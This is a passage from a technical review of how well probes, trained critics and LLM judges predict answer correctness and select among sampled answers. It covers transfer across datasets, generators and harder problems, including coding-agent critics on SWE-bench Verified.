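Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, looked for a signal that depends less on training. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier tokens. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If these weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the paper's measure of spread is

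1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The measure is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. It increases with a form of entropy and also indicates how easily further training would change the weights. Ostmeier and colleagues reasoned that training has not settled widely spread patterns, so answers that rely on them are more likely to be wrong. They therefore fixed the direction of the score before seeing any labels.

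The probe was trained on one number per head, the spread averaged over tokens. The table compares it with probes trained on other inputs, across five models and up to five datasets.

| Input to the probe | AUROC on the training dataset | Loss on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention | 0.867 | 0.131 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.818 | 0.176 |
| Changes between layers | 0.767 | 0.274 |
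| Hidden states | 0.868 | 0.299 |

The attention-spread and hidden-state probes did equally well on familiar data, but the hidden-state probe's score dropped more than twice as much on unseen datasets. These drops imply scores there of about 0.74 for the attention probe and about 0.57 for the hidden-state probe. The paper also reports that a transferred hidden-state probe reaches 0.739, which is inconsistent with the drop it reports.

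A plain average over all heads, with no training, had an AUROC of 0.736, practically the same as the transferred attention probe. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that training on one dataset adds little on another. But token entropy averaged only 0.646, so in these tests an internal signal was more informative across datasets than the token probabilities.

Answer length could explain part of this. A head that divides its weight evenly has a spread of 0.75 over four tokens and 0.99 over a hundred, so longer texts can have a higher spread, and wrong solutions are often longer. The untrained average did best on MATH, at 0.879, and worst on a fact-checking dataset, at 0.632. Ostmeier and colleagues did not include answer length among the nine methods they used for comparison. The main tests also used one answer per question, so they contain no pairs of answers to the same question.

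### Selection on unseen datasets

None of these studies tested best-of-N on an unseen task. Orgad et al. selected answers only on the datasets used for training, and Liu et al. measured only how accurately their probe classified single answers. Azizian et al., Poulis et al., Ying et al., Mehrafarin and Konstas, and Ostmeier et al. used AUROC for unseen tasks.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested probes on a different decision, when to abandon an attempt. It trained a small neural-network probe on GSM8K and applied it to OlympiadBench with the threshold unchanged, and did the reverse with another probe. In both directions, accuracy on the questions that were not abandoned was higher than with any baseline. Both datasets consist of mathematics problems, so this is evidence of transfer between difficulty levels within one skill.

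Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, came closer to testing selection. For each of 50 ARC-Challenge questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction for scoring options. The subtraction cancels whatever the options have in common, including the effect of the question's difficulty. On MMLU subjects in related fields, choosing the option with the highest score was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the one with the highest log probability. The same direction failed on TruthfulQA.

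These gains may not carry over to choosing among a generator's own samples, because people wrote the options here. The paper also appears under a much more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that Armstrong and colleagues have revised their view.

The most informative test used answers sampled from the generators themselves. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its final answer. They used only TriviaQA to train the probe and choose its layer and all other settings, then tested it on three other sets of factual questions, with ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

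The probe transferred well by the usual measures. With Qwen, the pooled AUROC was 0.913 on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about named people, places and things, and 0.826 on NQ-Open. The probe's calibration error on EntityQuestions was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for Qwen's verbalized confidence. The probe did less well on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Qwen answered only 6.6% correctly, and the probe's calibration error of 0.075 was slightly worse than the 0.066 from always predicting failure.

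The probes were much less successful at selecting answers. On all four datasets and with both models, the answer with the highest probe score was correct about as often as the majority vote, and far less often than the oracle ceiling. The average within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than scoring each answer by how often the model gave it. On every dataset, within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 below pooled AUROC.

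A within-question AUROC of 0.65 still has some value. If the AUROC weights every pair equally, it implies 30% recovery at N = 2, where a majority vote can't choose between two different answers. With more samples, a majority vote does about as well without a probe.

Another experiment by Xi and colleagues confirms that the useful part of the signal concerns the question. They fine-tuned a model to state the probe's score as its confidence. When they replaced the score for each training answer with the average score for its question, which removed the differences between answers to the same question, the calibration error on the unseen datasets fell from 0.113 to 0.099.

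All four datasets in the selection test require factual recall, so the test covers new datasets but not a new skill. Xi and colleagues also tested the TriviaQA probe on mathematics problems from MATH-500. Its ability to rank answers transferred, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

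## How trained verifiers and judges do on new tasks, generators and harder problems

Like Xi and colleagues' probe, a fine-tuned verifier can lose its calibration on a new task but still rank answers well. Verifiers and prompted judges need only an answer's text, not the generator's hidden states, so researchers have tested them on many more generators.

### One critic for many generators

Xiao and colleagues trained one critic, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model, on eight generators' answers to MMLU questions. The critic is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B. It takes the question, the full answer and the generator's name as input, and its score is the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Each generator supplied about 10,000 training answers. The test used about 3,500 other MMLU questions, the same ones for every generator, so no test question appeared in the training data with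 another generator's answer.

The general critic was compared with specific critics, each trained in the same way but on only one generator's answers. It did better than the specific critic for all eight generators, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. It was then tested on two generators and a dataset, TriviaQA, that it had never seen.

| What was new | Untrained P(True): AUROC | ECE | Critic trained on the target: AUROC | ECE | General critic: AUROC | ECE |
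|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Generator: Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.074 | 0.876 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Dataset: TriviaQA | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.895 | 0.023 | 0.896 | 0.105 |

The general critic performed almost as well on answers from a new generator. It ranked Phi-3-mini's answers better than a critic trained on that model's answers, and it ranked Qwen3-32B's about as well as a critic trained on those. The general critic had some advantage because it was trained on eight times as many answers. Still, a developer who already has labelled answers from several generators may not need any from the next one.

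One reason is that the critic depends little on being told which generator it is judging. When a version was given only the question, the chosen option and the generator's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. A version given only the question was 22 percentage points more accurate than random guessing, and adding the chosen option raised its accuracy by another 7 points. Much of the critic's success therefore comes from identifying questions that language models tend to get wrong, and much of the rest comes from its own subject knowledge.

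On TriviaQA, the general critic's AUROC matched that of a critic trained on that dataset, but its calibration error was more than four times as high. Xiao and colleagues used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 answers, to recalibrate the general critic's scores. This lowered its calibration error from 0.105 to 0.031, while its AUROC stayed at 0.896. Recalibration also raised the share of answers it classified correctly from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as for the critic trained on TriviaQA.

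The critic still ranked the answers well on the new dataset, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance of being correct as on MMLU. This is probably because the scores partly reflect how often answers to certain kinds of question are right, which differs between datasets. A user could immediately use the transferred critic to send the least reliable tenth of the answers to a reviewer, but would need a few hundred labelled answers from the new task before using it to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct.

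The equal AUROCs don't prove that the critic kept all its ranking ability when transferred, because the TriviaQA critic was trained on one generator's answers and the general critic on eight generators' answers. On MMLU, training on eight generators instead of one raised AUROC by 0.041, and Xiao and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained general critics on TriviaQA. A critic trained on eight generators' TriviaQA answers would therefore probably have beaten the transferred one. Each generator answered each question only once, so these AUROCs don't measure how well a critic would pick the best of N answers to the same question.

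Critics made of ordinary program code can depend more on the generator. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) used language models to write small sets of Python checks that predict whether GPT-4.1's outputs are correct, then applied the checks unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For checks written by GPT-5.4, the F1 score fell only from 79.6 to 78.7 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but from 85.1 to 49.7 on ComplexFuncBench, which tests calls to external functions. The GPT-4.1 scores may be inflated because the checks were developed on those same outputs, and F1 also changes with the base rate.

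### Hard questions and strong generators

Overall AUROC doesn't show whether a critic tends to reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Variation in Verification* that these errors have different causes. They used 15 language models both as generators and as prompted judges, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning about a text. Each model wrote 64 answers to every question, and the judges evaluated eight of them, four correct and four incorrect where possible. The judges reasoned step by step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 generators on it.

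Judges approved a larger share of correct answers on easy questions than on hard ones, but their ability to reject incorrect answers had no consistent relationship with difficulty. They reject more correct answers on hard questions because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own solution, which is more likely to be wrong when the question is hard. In the hard group of problems, another language model found a mistake in the judge's own solution for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers.

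The generator's strength mainly affected how well verifiers detected incorrect answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had approved every correct answer, its AUROC by the yes-or-no formula would be 0.84 for the weaker generator and 0.59 for the stronger one. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong generators are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

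Labelling errors could exaggerate this trend. A strong generator makes few mistakes, so correct answers that the labelling program wrongly marks as incorrect make up a larger share of the answers labelled incorrect. When a judge rightly approves them, its approvals are counted as mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used a language model as a second check to reduce such errors, and they compared generators on questions that all of them sometimes got wrong. Labelling errors alone probably can't explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

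A stronger judge helps mainly on questions of medium difficulty. On these, balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones) rose steadily with the judge's own success at solving problems. On the hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable judges.

These patterns determine where a critic is worth using. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged incorrect, the gap among the remaining answers was only 2.5 points. The smaller model gained more because its errors were easier to detect. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard questions, the gain was at most about 10 points whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, partly because very easy and very hard questions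 leave little room for any critic to improve accuracy.

### Verifier gain

A developer choosing a critic for a particular generator would like to predict the benefit without running a full selection experiment. For this, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of rejection sampling on a question equals the critic's precision there, so the difference is the improvement it brings. In terms of the true positive rate t, the false positive rate f and the base rate π,

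verifier gain = π(1 − π)(t − f) / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the selection gain when the same yes-or-no critic chooses between two answers, and the denominator is the share of answers it approves. A stronger generator can make the verifier gain much smaller. In the previous test, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate was 0.32 with the weaker generator and 0.83 with the stronger one. If it approves 95% of correct answers and half of all answers are correct, the verifier gain is 25 points with the weaker generator and 3 points with the stronger one.

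Lu and colleagues evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. To check their verifier gain measure, they ran real rejection sampling with all 144 pairings of 12 small models as generator and critic. The system stopped at the first answer the critic approved, or kept the last one if the critic rejected them all. Verifier gain predicted the measured gains better with up to ten attempts than with up to three, as expected, since the measure assumes unlimited attempts. Lu and colleagues conclude that it predicts real gains reliably. However, their evidence is a correlation, which shows that pairings with a higher verifier gain tend to benefit more, but not that the benefit is as large as the measure predicts.

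Verifier gain probably overstates the improvement from rejection sampling in some cases, because Lu and colleagues compute precision over a whole dataset, which mixes ranking between questions with ranking within them. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and a critic approves every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. The critic's precision is 90% and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But rejection sampling would return the first answer to the easy question and, having approved none, the tenth answer to the hard one, so average accuracy would still be 50%. Accuracy on answered questions would rise by 40 points only if the system could decline to answer the hard one.

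Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging other models in their family, such as other Qwen3 models, and most from judging other families. Stronger models were better at judging other families, but they approved more incorrect answers when these came from themselves or their own family.

Lu and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. When the solutions were more similar, one model approved more of the other's incorrect answers, and the gain was smaller for pairs from different families. This may be because a judge that solves the problem itself is more likely to make the same mistake as the generator if their training was similar, and then to take the matching answer as confirmation.

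Lu and colleagues also suggest that a second check finds few further mistakes in some models' solutions. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work while solving a problem has probably already corrected the mistakes it can detect.

The link with similarity could have another cause. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are correct, so similarity may partly measure the generator's strength, and strong generators' errors are harder to detect anyway. A test would have to compare critics of equal ability on the same generator's answers. Still, the advice to choose a critic from a different family is easy to follow.

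Gains also varied by task and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in factual recall. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid by applying the rules, but checking a historical date requires the correct date. A critic's gain in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will help with factual questions.

### Olympiad proofs

Most of these benchmarks have short final answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on complete solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the 200 solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

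One task was to find the first incorrect step or report that there was none. On an older benchmark with the same task, ProcessBench, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3. On Hard2Verify it scored 37.3. The metric is Balanced F1, which is not an AUROC. It is the harmonic mean of two rates:

Balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of correct solutions that the critic reports as free of errors, and b is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies exactly the right step. The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low. A critic that approves every solution has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.

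Random guessing would score below 50, the figure Pandit and colleagues use for chance, because the solutions average about nine steps and a guess would rarely pick the right one. A score of 37.3 is poor, but it may still be better than chance.

The results differ when the critic only has to judge whether the whole solution is correct. The second column below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions the critic accepts and the share of flawed solutions it rejects. For yes-or-no verdicts, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.

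| Critic | First error: Balanced F1 | Whole solution: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 57.0 |

The process reward model's verdicts therefore had an AUROC of about 0.67, which is weak but better than the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 suggests. Llama-3.3-70B's first-error score fell further, from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5. The weaker critics failed mostly because they marked almost every step as correct.

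Harder problems are only one possible cause of the lower scores. Hard2Verify also has stronger generators, stricter marking and many more questions that require a proof instead of a short answer. The generator clearly affected the scores. Claude Sonnet 4's solutions were the weakest of the three models', with only 4 of 72 entirely correct, and all three models found errors in them more easily than in the others. This agrees with the results in *Variation in Verification*.

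Critics did considerably better with more time to reason. The Balanced F1 of gpt-oss-120B for marking every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. All of these critics date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a weak guide to how well current models would do.

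### Critics for coding agents

Coding agents fix reported software faults (issues) by reading files, editing them and running commands, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Critic models judge the record of an agent's whole run, and unit tests usually determine whether that run is labelled correct.

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to explain its reasoning and then predict whether a run had succeeded. They tested it on 43,445 runs on issues absent from its training data. It classified 78% of the runs correctly, compared with the 66% that approving every run would have achieved. It correctly classified 85% of the successful runs and 64% of the failed ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. This is a fairly weak test of generalisation, because the training and test runs came from the same agent and the same three collections of issues. Even so, the AUROC ranged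 from 0.60 on one collection to 0.78 on another. Hu and Chong did not test selection.

Two other agent critics have both AUROC and best-of-N results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues outside their training data.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on runs from four collections of issues other than SWE-bench Verified and compared it with earlier critics from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE. Qwen3-Coder Flash and Qwen3-Coder Max each attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified 32 times.

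| Critic | Flash: AUROC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best-of-32 | Max: AUROC | Max: ECE | Max: best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |
| No critic, one attempt | – | – | 51.6% | – | – | 67.0% |

For Flash, the SWE-Gym critic and SWE-RM had almost the same AUROC, but selecting attempts with SWE-RM raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points over a single attempt, while selecting with the SWE-Gym critic lowered it slightly. For both generators, the SWE-Gym critic had a higher AUROC than the DeepSWE critic but lower accuracy after selection. Shum and colleagues computed each AUROC over all 16,000 attempts, so at most 0.2% of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts it compares are from the same issue.

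SWE-RM probably leads partly because it can process more text than earlier critics. Most of those were limited to about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the attempts fit within that limit. When Shum and colleagues tested different limits on their own kind of critic, accuracy after selection was 67.4% with 32,000 tokens and 74.4% with 256,000.

The amount of training data also mattered. For some critics trained on fewer than 5,000 runs, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to the critics giving very high scores to unfamiliar failed attempts. In Dorner and colleagues' theory, the same kind of error makes best-of-N deteriorate.

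They also found two early critics that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but differed in AUROC by 0.095. The one with the higher AUROC was also better calibrated and worked well as a reward for training an agent, while training with the other collapsed. So evaluators can't infer AUROC from selection results either, and a critic good enough to choose among attempts may still be a bad reward.

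The other example is the critic that Wang and colleagues used both to choose among attempts and to stop early. Its training data came mostly from real work with users. Only 4% of this material had success labels, which were based on code survival, the share of the agent's code that remained in the final accepted version. Because so few labels were available, the critic also learned to predict 24 kinds of behaviour, such as insufficient testing, that a language model had labelled in every run.

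Each issue had eight attempts, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows percentage-point gains over picking an attempt at random, on issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Every critic except the one in the first row was trained on data from real work and some benchmark runs.

| Critic's training | AUROC | Gain, 4 Sonnet attempts | Gain, 4 Opus attempts | Gain, all 8 attempts |
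|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.59 | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Code survival as a fraction, plus behaviours | 0.62 | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Code survival only | 0.62 | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Full code survival or not, plus behaviours | 0.62 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Three critics each had an AUROC of 0.62, but their selection gains with eight attempts ranged from −12.3 to +15.9 points. With 148 issues, the margin of error is about ±7 points, so that range is too wide to be due to chance.

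The best critic gained 15.9 points on the mixture of both models' attempts, but only 3.9 and 2.6 points when all the attempts came from one model. The critic in the second row was slightly better than chance on each model's attempts but far worse than chance on the mixture. Most of the difference between the mixed and single-model results probably comes from which model's attempts a critic prefers. If one model solves more of these issues, a critic that favours that model's style will gain on the mixture even if it can't tell the model's good attempts from its bad ones. Wang and colleagues are right that the result is evidence that the critic works across models, but a user who runs a single model would probably gain much less.

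Only 148 of the 500 issues had both successful and failed attempts, so the best critic's gain over the whole benchmark is about 4.7 points.

The critic trained only on benchmark runs scored slightly below chance on real work, with an AUROC of 0.45 for predicting whether code survived and 0.48 for predicting whether developers accepted it. Passing unit tests and producing code that people keep are different goals, so the definition of correctness changed along with the task.

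Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, later tested both critics on two newer generators, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. They also used different agent software from OpenHands, which had produced the critics' training runs. The issues were again those in SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts at each. For comparison, the table includes Agentic Rubrics, a method in which a language model inspects the code and writes a checklist for each issue.

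| Critic | Nemotron: accuracy | Nemotron: recovery | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 58.6% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues' critic | 58.4% | −1% | 62.0% | −18% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 24% | 65.6% | 8% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 17% | 67.6% | 22% |
| Perfect critic | 76.2% | 100% | 78.6% | 100% |

SWE-RM still helped, but it achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Its earlier gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points came from choosing among 32 attempts, so the drop to about 3 points may be partly due to having fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues' critic chose among eight attempts in both studies, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. Its 4.7-point gain on the whole benchmark disappeared with one generator and became a 2.5-point loss with the other.

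The generators and the agent software changed together, so the results don't show which of them caused the decline. New software changes the format of the record the critic judges, which could lower the critic's performance even if the agent's mistakes were the same. The checklists needed no training on past runs, but they often gave two or more attempts the same top score. This happened on 57% of the issues with Nemotron and 89% with Qwen.

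Yao and colleagues reached 67.6% and 71.4% with their method, which scores unfinished runs and continues only the promising ones. This produces a different set of attempts from the one the other critics selected from, so the improvement is not a selection gain on the same samples.
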